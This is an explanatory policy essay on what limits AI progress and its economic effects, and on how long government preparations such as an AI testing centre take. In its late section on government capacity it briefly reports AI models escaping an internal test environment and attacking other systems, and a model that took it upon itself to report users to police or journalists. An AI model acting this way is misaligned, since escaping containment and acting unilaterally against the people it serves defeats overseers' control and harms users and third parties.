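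Brazil and El Salvador both saved little, had poorly educated workforces and were growing slowly after major reforms. If a shortage of savings were holding a country back, borrowers should be paying high interest rates. Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was above 30% in 1998, and its foreign debt had reached 460% of its exports. El Salvador, by contrast, had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were looking for borrowers abroad. Money sent home by emigrants had surged without raising investment. Returns to schooling were also among the highest in the region in Brazil but below average in El Salvador.

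Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil had more good projects than it could fund, while El Salvador had money but too few good projects to invest it in. Tax cuts to attract investors might therefore have hurt Brazil by reducing public saving and raising its already high interest rates. The World Bank had recently given Brazil nearly the opposite advice, telling it to improve its investment climate.

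Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, later made the reasoning more systematic. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, lists the four signs of a binding constraint that came out of this work. If a shortage of skilled testers were limiting a country's ability to check AI systems, planners could expect to see the following:

1. **A high shadow price.** Employers would pay unusually well for experienced testers.
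2. **A response when the constraint loosens.** The number of completed tests would rise soon after more testers became available.
3. **Attempts to get around it.** AI companies would train their own testers or automate the work.
4. **Success for those who need it least.** Automated question-and-answer tests would flourish, while tests that need a team of biologists would stay rare. Development economists call this "camels and hippos", because an observer who sees only camels can guess that water is scarce.

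The first sign can mislead when something distorts the price, as in Santos and Hani's examples of subsidised electricity and capped interest rates. Similarly, a ministry with a rigid pay scale may pay testers an ordinary salary during a severe shortage. The shortage would then show up as vacancies rather than higher pay.

A shortage alone does not show that a constraint binds. In Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, workers averaged 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker in 2010. But they also earned about 36% less than similar workers elsewhere with the same schooling, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. If education were the binding constraint, employers in Chiapas should have been paying a premium for it.

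### Objections to growth diagnostics

The method infers a cause from its symptoms, so it depends on knowing how often each symptom accompanies each cause. Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, proposed making this explicit with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that testers are the binding constraint, and that testers' pay would be high in 80% of cases where they are and 30% of cases where they aren't. Seeing high pay raises the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64%, leaving a 36% chance that testers aren't the binding constraint.

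Hausmann and colleagues conceded that this would be better in theory than a decision tree, but kept the tree because people find it easier to follow. For AI policy, there is also no record of past cases from which to take the percentages. Rodrik admits that even for economies the evidence seldom settles which constraint binds, and defends the method as a way to cut a long list of possible constraints to a short one.

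Lippolis reports that Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf object that the framework fails when a country lacks both the supply of something and the demand for it. AI testing may well be such a case. If no law requires tests, few employers want testers, so pay stays low and few people train for the work. Testers would then not appear scarce under the price test. If Parliament relied on that result and passed a testing law, there could be too few testers to carry it out.

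Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against applying growth diagnostics indiscriminately. According to Lippolis, they object that the method always treats more investment as the route to growth, when an economy may need to use its existing investment better. Lippolis partly agrees, and thinks the method is better at starting growth in a stagnant economy than at improving one already growing fast. Leipziger and Zagha, in *Getting Out of the Rut*, endorse tackling one or two constraints as they emerge, but admit that this is "easier said than done".

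Francisco Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The method's inventors have more or less accepted his point in practice, since their country reports often recommend tackling several constraints at once. The testing centre example supports it too, because the ministry has to shorten building and hiring together to get below 12 months.

Critics have also questioned whether growth is the right goal. IDS's *Growth Diagnostics* (2009) argues that growth alone does not guarantee less poverty or address persistent inequality. The method's inventors reply that growth is the most direct route to better living conditions, but a planner can run the same diagnostic tests with a different objective. The choice of objective matters for AI because what limits the number of tests a country runs may differ from what limits the harm it prevents.

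The binding constraint can also move, as it did in the Dominican Republic. Modest reforms in the early 1990s set off about a decade of rapid growth. Tourism did well despite weak public institutions, partly because all-inclusive resorts could supply their own security and infrastructure. Banks grew quickly too, but the regulator was too weak to control them. When the banking system collapsed, the rescue added over 20% of national income to the public debt.

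Hausmann and colleagues take this as evidence that other constraints tighten as an economy grows. That reading is fair, but a government looking only for the most binding constraint in 1991 would probably not have chosen bank regulation. Britain's former aid department had analysts examine constraints in every sector, which takes much more information and work. Lippolis doubts that any method can predict which constraints will bind later.

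### Symptoms and specialists

A planner can identify the right bottleneck and still misunderstand its cause. Suppose the testing centre has 15 vacancies it can't fill. The country may have too few qualified people, or plenty who work elsewhere and can't easily move, or enough willing applicants who give up during a nine-month security check. Santos and Hani draw similar distinctions between a lack of skills, a misallocation of skills, and rules that make hiring costly or risky. A new university course would help only with a lack of skills, and would lengthen the queue if the security check is the cause.

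Specialists also tend to find bottlenecks in their own field. An electrical engineer who studies AI may conclude that electricity matters most, and a lawyer may conclude the same about liability. Both may be sincere, since each knows the obstacles in one field in detail and the others only roughly.

Even the inventors of growth diagnostics may have done this. After ruling out high taxes, financial instability, weak property rights and other possible causes of slow growth in El Salvador, they settled on a shortage of new business ideas, which they called a problem of "self-discovery". Hausmann and Rodrik had published *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* two years earlier. The diagnosis may well have been right, but elimination can mislead if the list of possible causes is incomplete. Some causes are also hard to rule out. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding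 Constraint to Growth* that finance remains especially difficult to eliminate after more than a decade of practice.

One partial remedy is to have specialists state what else would have to be true for their proposals to make sense. In the slides for *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) suggests working back from a proposed reform to the model of the economy that would justify it, and then to the evidence we should see if that model is right. When Rodrik taught an exercise on South Africa to senior World Bank economists, they were surprisingly quick each year to drop the explanations they usually worked on, such as poor governance and bad infrastructure. This is encouraging, although Rodrik led the discussion and may have influenced them.

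### What to ask about a claimed bottleneck

When an adviser tells the ministry that a shortage of testers is "the bottleneck", the ministry should first ask for evidence, beyond a count of vacancies, that the shortage limits testing. The adviser should be able to point to a time or place with more testers and show that more tests were completed, or explain why the usual signs of a binding constraint are missing. Claims that chips or electricity will hold back AI need the same kind of evidence.

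The ministry also needs to know who controls the constraint. It can speed up its own hiring, but only parliament can grant legal authority, however much money the ministry has. Control also matters for limits on AI itself, because planners shouldn't count on a shortage lasting if a company can make billions by getting around it.

The time it takes to loosen a constraint also matters. Training a biologist to test AI systems might take three years, while borrowing one from a university might take three months. If the training will eventually be necessary, the ministry may have to start it now, even though another constraint binds today.

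Finally, the ministry should ask which constraint will bind next. A builder who offers to finish the facility in nine months may charge for all 15 months saved, but the centre will open only 12 months sooner because hiring will then hold it up. The ministry should either ask for the price of a 12-month job or spend the difference on faster hiring.

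## What limits AI development and its economic effects

A few foreign companies control most of the inputs to AI development, so the ministry can do little about their supply. The ministry can still find out which inputs are scarce, how long each shortage will probably last and who is trying to end it.

### Chips, memory and packaging

Every advanced AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for them to work at full speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how the worst shortage moved from packaging to memory.

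In late 2024 and early 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all the chip-packaging capacity of the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC expanded and the shortage eased during 2025, but it may not be over. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging capacity will grow from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to at least 120,000 by the end of 2026, and says even this is unlikely to loosen supply.

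Memory then became the tighter limit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and all three have effectively sold out. In May, Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which is good evidence that memory is a binding constraint.

Advanced logic was the least binding limit in 2025, even though TSMC makes about 90% of it. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's packaging and memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for new factories. Epoch AI expects logic supply to tighten too, as the next generation of AI chips moves to a newer manufacturing process.

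A government that had planned in 2024 around a long packaging shortage would have been planning for the wrong bottleneck within a year. Output also grew quickly throughout. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. So far, supply has kept growing despite bottlenecks in this supply chain, but more slowly than buyers want. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported research finding that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

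Measuring AI capacity by raw computing power alone can also mislead. Epoch AI's index of the capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Governments have some control over who gets AI chips. American export controls largely closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

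### Electricity and data centres

The largest AI data centres now need nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI (2026). OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical building times of one to two years for a large cluster of chips and one to three years for a data centre of a gigawatt or more, but individual projects vary widely. Elon Musk's xAI finished a cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Meta's 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site will take four to five years and should open in late 2029 or 2030. Because of these lead times, most of the very large sites that will be running in 2028 must already be under construction or close to it, so the ministry can count them when planning.

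Electricity probably determines where companies build data centres and how soon a particular site opens, but the evidence that it caps the world's total computing power is weak. A Stanford course page calls it the current bottleneck because energy capacity is growing by only 15% a year and computing power can grow no faster than its slowest input. If that argument were right, the world's stock of AI computing power could not have roughly tripled in 2025, as it did. Data centres can take electricity from other users, just as AI companies take logic chip supply from phone makers, and each generation of chips does more with a given amount of power. Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* relays the opposite view, that power and buildings have fairly simple supply chains and companies can expand them with enough money, though neither it nor the course page is a strong source.

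### Money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year. That is almost 1% of world economic output and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a growing share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, and the two companies together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they began at 20% and kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Their growth has to slow towards the industry's rate before then.

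Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its spending every year for the quadrupling to continue after that, even allowing for cheaper chips. Doubling alone would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world economy. Investors could sustain that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that the computing power used in training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase as large as the one in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, because a company with a flat budget still adds chips every year and its researchers can still find better ways to use them. Even so, money is a strong candidate for the binding constraint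 at the end of the decade, because investors can change their minds about funding much faster than companies can build factories.

### Data

Companies that train language models have used a large part of the text people have written. According to the same forum post, they will have no comparable new supply after this decade. They increasingly train models on practice tasks instead, which AI can help make. An employee of a leading AI company said at a 2025 workshop that they had used AI tools to build about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have made unaided.

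Data about particular workplaces is harder to synthesize. An AI system that schedules operations in a hospital may need data on how hospitals actually do it, including the exceptions that staff never write down. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research and much less about hospitals, factories or courts. Nobody seems to have a good measure of how tight this constraint is. It is unusual because hospitals and ministries control it, and they can share their data within months or withhold it for years.

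### Checking a forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examines how far electricity, chip manufacturing, data and delays inside the computers would let training grow. It concludes that a training run of 2×10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4 in 2022, would probably be feasible by 2030.

The forum post estimates that the leading models trained in 2024 used about 3×10²⁶ operations. To reach the forecast level by 2030, training runs must grow about threefold a year. Epoch AI's latest figure for growth since 2020 is fivefold a year, so the forecast is on track and may prove too low. But there is little public data on the largest models since early 2025, and the most expensive years are still to come. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later study, again finds that the trends can continue to 2030. It lists nervous investors,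 tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons that growth might slow down or speed up.

This forecast has held up better than most forecasts that give a date for AGI, partly because its claim is more modest. It covers only what the inputs allow and does not predict what a model trained with 2×10²⁹ operations could do.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

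If AI systems can do AI research, they might find ways to get much more from existing chips, which would make the limits on hardware matter far less. New ideas about AI are easy to propose but often take a lot of computing power to test, so whether this can happen depends largely on how much the experiments need.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered researchers from AI companies, government and universities to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how research works. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress becomes explosive. In another, AI takes over the research in the same way, but each further advance is so much harder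 to find that progress levels off.

A third picture uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which researchers spend five thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. If AI does the researchers' part instantly, the project still takes five weeks, so faster thinking and coding can at most double the speed of research. In a fourth picture, progress may be very rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so researchers remain central.

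People who expect an explosion reply that the five weeks of waiting could be shortened, because a better researcher chooses better experiments, runs them on a smaller scale and drops the hopeless ones early. If AI cut the necessary computing to a fifth, the project would take one week, and research would go ten times as fast. So the dispute is about how far good judgement can replace experiments, which is close to what Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about.

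Recent evidence is consistent with both views. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has lately been doubling about every month. This measures how much they use the tools, not how much faster they make discoveries. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate could be an early stage of an explosion, or it could be approaching a ceiling of two, as in the ten-week example.

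Toner and colleagues expected people to interpret the same evidence differently. Someone who expects slow progress can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks so far, while someone who expects fast progress can call any remaining obstacle a temporary problem with the tools. Participants nevertheless broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this possibility justified preparing now. It could happen largely out of sight inside a company, with few outward effects until the resulting systems began to act in the world.

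Some participants doubted that skill at AI research would carry over quickly to other fields, a doubt common among people with long timelines. AI would need more data, and many fields may also depend on trial and error in the physical world. A chemist who must see the result of one experiment before designing the next can't save much time by thinking faster. If most fields are like that, governments would have some time after AI research is automated before the largest effects reach other fields.

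### How one slow task holds back an economy

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the part of a complicated process that is hardest to replace limits the whole process. This is the general idea of the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

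Economists express this with a production function, a formula for total output Y in terms of the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights αᵢ measure the importance of each task and add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as its output grows. A task with unlimited output therefore drops out of the sum, but the other tasks still limit total output.

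The arithmetic is simplest when σ = 0.5, because the exponents become −1:

Y = 1 / Σ(αᵢ / Yᵢ)

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1 and AI improves nine tenths of them m-fold, while the people and machines assigned to each task stay where they are. Total output becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/m)

Speeding up nine tenths of the work 10-fold multiplies output by 5.3. A 100-fold speedup multiplies it by 9.2, and an unlimited one by only 10, because the remaining tenth is no faster. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to nine tenths of the work instead of the half that was sped up in the research project.

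The tenfold ceiling on output assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI did nine tenths of the tasks at no cost and everyone moved to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and total output could rise 100-fold. Retraining that many people would take years, and many of them might be bad at the new work. Still, governments can loosen the constraint by helping people change jobs.

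In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), two Stanford economists derive a general version for tasks that together account for a share s of the economy's costs. If AI makes those tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| σ | Software only (2% of the economy) | Half of the economy | Nine tenths of the economy |
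|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 8 | 1,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer even at σ = 0.5. In the version of the argument published this summer, Jones assumes that AI replaces all cognitive work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and finds a gain of 19%. That matches σ = 0.2 in the table. With σ = 0.75, the same assumption would make the economy eight times as large, so the 19% figure should be quoted with its σ.

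### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti first measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They had ChatGPT's research tool list tasks that an industry has needed throughout the period, such as painting a car, and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

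They call the use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation were half the pace taken from ChatGPT, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate the future. In their model, automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and research produces ideas that improve the machines and allow more automation. They run the simulation with two sets of numbers. The first continues the pattern of private business since 1950. The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year.

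In the March 2026 draft, growth in the slow case rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a steady 2%. In the fast case, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Real income can't be infinite, so the model stops being useful at that point. In Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040, compared with just under 10% in the March draft, while the slow case hardly changes.

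The eventual fate of growth depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In their baseline, where the share of tasks done by people dwindles but never quite reaches zero, it is roughly:

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)] / g

Here h is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks (0.5%), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is total economic growth (3%). When Φ is above 1, each round of growth leads to a larger round of automation, and growth explodes. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 in the first case, where x = 1.7% (0.95 by their exact calculation), and about 2 in the second, where x = 4%.

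The slow case is therefore very close to the threshold for explosive growth. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, its Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode there too. The model's dates are just as sensitive to its assumptions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February talk in which Jones and Tonetti put explosive growth 75 years away. Assuming that all machines will improve like computers brings it forward by about four decades.

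Jones and Tonetti try versions of the slow case in which machines eventually do everything, in which people always keep 3% of the tasks, and in which the human share fades away. The three economies look the same for about 75 years, which is more useful for a planner to know than any of the dates above. If AI continues past patterns, the ministry can plan for that period without knowing whether machines will ever do every job.

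### The case for faster change

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, accepts the logic of weak links but expects robots capable of general human labour by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots can do all the jobs like these that growth requires, human labour stops being the weak link and the value of σ matters much less. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

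Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points to three features missing from the model, any of which would speed up growth. In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportion, but companies would surely aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones notes in the slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, which supports this objection. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and no digital workers that a company could copy as fast as it could buy chips. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

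The critics have a strong case about cognitive work and a weaker one about physical work. AI has improved at cognitive work far faster than the automation in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. For physical work, Bayesian Investor relies largely on the growing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that the trend will carry over to robots. Self-driving cars suggest that progress there could be slower, because they were winning desert races in 2005 but took more than 20 years to become an ordinary service in even some cities.

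Older technologies spread slowly too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in American industry until 1920. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research finding that firms still turn research spending into ideas, and ideas into growth, as well as ever. Something else has slowed them down, perhaps an ageing population, regulation or the slow spread of good methods from leading firms to the rest. Many new ideas from AI would not remove those obstacles.

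*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress may therefore not settle this disagreement.

### Why harm may come before the benefits

Weak links delay the benefits of AI because most tasks in a process have to improve before the whole process does. Jones argues in the same essay that weak links may also bring harm sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at writing software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before that AI made people much richer.

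Under this production function, disrupting a task can lower output by much more than improving it could raise output. In an economy of ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output rises by only 11% if AI makes one task infinitely productive, but falls by 47% if an attack cuts one task's output by 90%.

But attackers have weak links too. A biological attack takes materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the pathogen, so a would-be terrorist who gets only the design from AI may still be unable to carry it out. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, so AI will probably make them easier sooner. For each kind of harm, the ministry should ask which step stops people today and whether AI is about to remove that obstacle. The testing centre could also use the answers to decide what to test first.

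Jones thinks this risk justifies far more spending on safety, and that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American output, would be easy to defend. Jones starts from the common practice among economists of valuing the prevention of one death at $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of output a year. A finance minister would first ask how much risk the spending would remove, and Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves this out.

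### What a planner can infer about order and speed

These limits suggest that AI will improve soonest at work it can do and check on a computer, including programming, mathematics, hacking and parts of AI research. Office work in other fields should follow as companies collect the data and reorganise. Work that needs robots, buildings or new laws will probably take longer. National growth figures should change late because they depend on all these kinds of work. A ministry that waited for economic statistics to change before building the testing centre would therefore probably be too late to prepare for AI's earliest effects.

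Planners can see new chips and data centres coming a year or more ahead, so they can make a fair estimate of the world's computing power in 2028. How much AI will be able to do with it is far less certain, because better algorithms don't require new factories and can spread in days.

AI can also ease the constraints on its own progress. It already helps to make training data, and revenue from AI pays for more chips. It may reduce the computing power that experiments need and eventually help to design factories and robots. This gives the ministry another reason not to count on a shortage lasting when somebody would profit from ending it. For example, a plan that relies on scarce memory chips to hold AI back until 2035 would be a poor one.

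AI is less likely to overcome other limits. It can't create land, make voters trust a new institution or oblige a legislature to meet sooner. Some of these limits also slow preparations. Parliament needs 18 months to give the testing centre its legal authority, and faster AI research won't shorten that.

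## Preparations that take years to build

The ministry can't make parliament sit sooner, but it can choose when to start everything else. To choose well, it needs only a rough forecast and a realistic estimate of how long the work takes.

### The chance of being ready in time

Let F(t) be the probability that transformative AI arrives within t years. The lead time L of a preparation is the time from the decision to start until it works. If the ministry starts today, the chance of being ready in time is:

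1 − F(L)

On Toby Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives is 10% within three years, 20% within five and 50% within twelve. Suppose the ministry wants an AI inspectorate with its own staff and legal powers, which takes five years to set up. If the ministry starts now, the inspectorate has an 80% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives. If it also finds the critical jobs and cuts the setup time to three years, the chance rises to 90%. If it waits seven years before starting the five-year setup, the chance falls to 50%.

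These figures are too optimistic for dangerous capabilities that arrive before transformative AI. They also exclude partial readiness, though a half-built inspectorate might still do some good.

Waiting one year lowers the chance of being ready by F(L+1) − F(L), which is the probability that AI arrives in the year the ministry gave up. Waiting also saves some money, since the ministry pays a year less of interest and running costs. If being ready in time averts damage B and waiting a year saves c, the ministry should start now when:

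B × [F(L+1) − F(L)] > c

Suppose waiting saves 9 million. The next table gives the expected loss from waiting a year under three forecasts. The figures for the early and late forecasts are invented.

| Forecast | F(5) | F(6) | Loss if B is 300 million | Loss if B is 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 68% | 24 million | 240 million |
| Middle (Ord) | 20% | 24% | 12 million | 120 million |
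| Late | 3% | 4% | 3 million | 30 million |

With 300 million at stake, the early and middle forecasters want to start now and the late one would rather wait, but with 3 billion at stake all three want to start now. The late forecaster is 97% sure that the inspectorate will be ready, but one percent of 3 billion is 30 million, which is more than the 9 million saved by waiting. So people who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive can agree on when to start a preparation, provided it costs little compared with the harm it averts.

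The argument for starting early fails in several cases. Somebody who is certain that AI will arrive within five years should spend the money on something faster, because the inspectorate would be late either way. The ministry can usually put off preparations that take only months. If it waits to buy more computers, for example, it can usually get better ones. Starting early is also wasteful when the design depends on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. A laboratory built around today's models might need rebuilding before it is useful.

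### What slows governments down

In the United States, a new regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Congress may first have to pass a law authorising it. The White House took 180 days just to turn a January 2025 executive order into an AI Action Plan, and in that time the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled.

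The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that three members of Congress published this month, has the same problem. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft tomorrow, they would begin in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers before then, during 2027.

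Governments move faster when they already have the power they need. In 2024, the American cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect a faulty product within two days. Congress had to negotiate and pass its main pandemic relief law, which took little more than a week. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write policy playbooks now, setting out which legal powers they could use for each kind of AI risk and how they would keep senior decision makers informed as risks emerge.

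But governments can lose powers they already have. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allowed the president to demand information from companies when national defence required it, and the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The Trump administration dropped that requirement in January 2025. The act's main powers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them when the CNAS report went to press.

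Access to information has mostly depended on AI companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in 2024 to let government testers examine models before release, but Egan and colleagues found little evidence of what Google and xAI were sharing. Openness can also hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that one of its models, when told to take initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists, though other companies' models turned out to do the same. Lawyers for one developer reportedly advised it not to help the government assess whether its models could assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the results might create legal liability.

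State laws leave large gaps in what AI companies must disclose. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on American technology policy, points out that neither California's nor New York's transparency law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

Testing a model requires people who know how to do it, as well as access to the model. The skills needed to design a good test are largely those needed to train a leading model, which pays far better. In 2025, the best-paid job in the US government's budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team.

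Writing a good test also takes time. The US testing body and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and produced their first joint test, DualChem, 20 months later, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company has run it on about 30 leading models, which usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The partners may not have worked on DualChem for the whole 20 months, but a government that needed such a test couldn't count on having one within a year.

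IFP cites RAND estimates that a data centre able to protect AI models from the most capable foreign spies would cost $37–50 million for a small trial version and $277–345 million at full scale.

Three years of the US testing body's entire budget wouldn't cover the cheapest of these. The body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the budget of its British equivalent, the AI Security Institute. Egan and colleagues give the British figure as $88 million for the 2026 fiscal year, after an initial $134 million, and recommend $59.2 million a year for the American body.

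IFP wants at least $84 million and has proposed a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, including all other costs. At that rate, the present budget would fund roughly 22 people.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been standing in since.

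Money is probably CAISSI's tightest constraint, because no pay reform would let it hire 160 more people on $10 million. If Congress multiplied the budget by eight next year, pay and slow hiring would soon become the tightest constraints. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly describes more funding as necessary but insufficient. It suggests a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. The ministry could set up something like that well before its own inspectorate opened.

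### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, published their essay in April. Its advice is that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and meanwhile build the ability to regulate it well. They rest this on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how society should handle it.
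3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Institutions able to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Under Ord's distribution, the chance of the first is roughly 40%, and the lead times above are good evidence for the fourth. Libertarians are most likely to reject the third. Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI may become as important to armies as nuclear fission. That is a fair answer to somebody who expects AI to become that powerful, but the essay observes that opponents of regulation often don't, so the disagreement is partly about how powerful AI will become and not only about the role of government.

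Most of the proposed measures would help governments get information. Companies would publish basic safety information and give regulators more sensitive details in confidence, and independent auditors would later check both. Employees who warned the government about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, pay for independent testers, share findings with allies and set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft.

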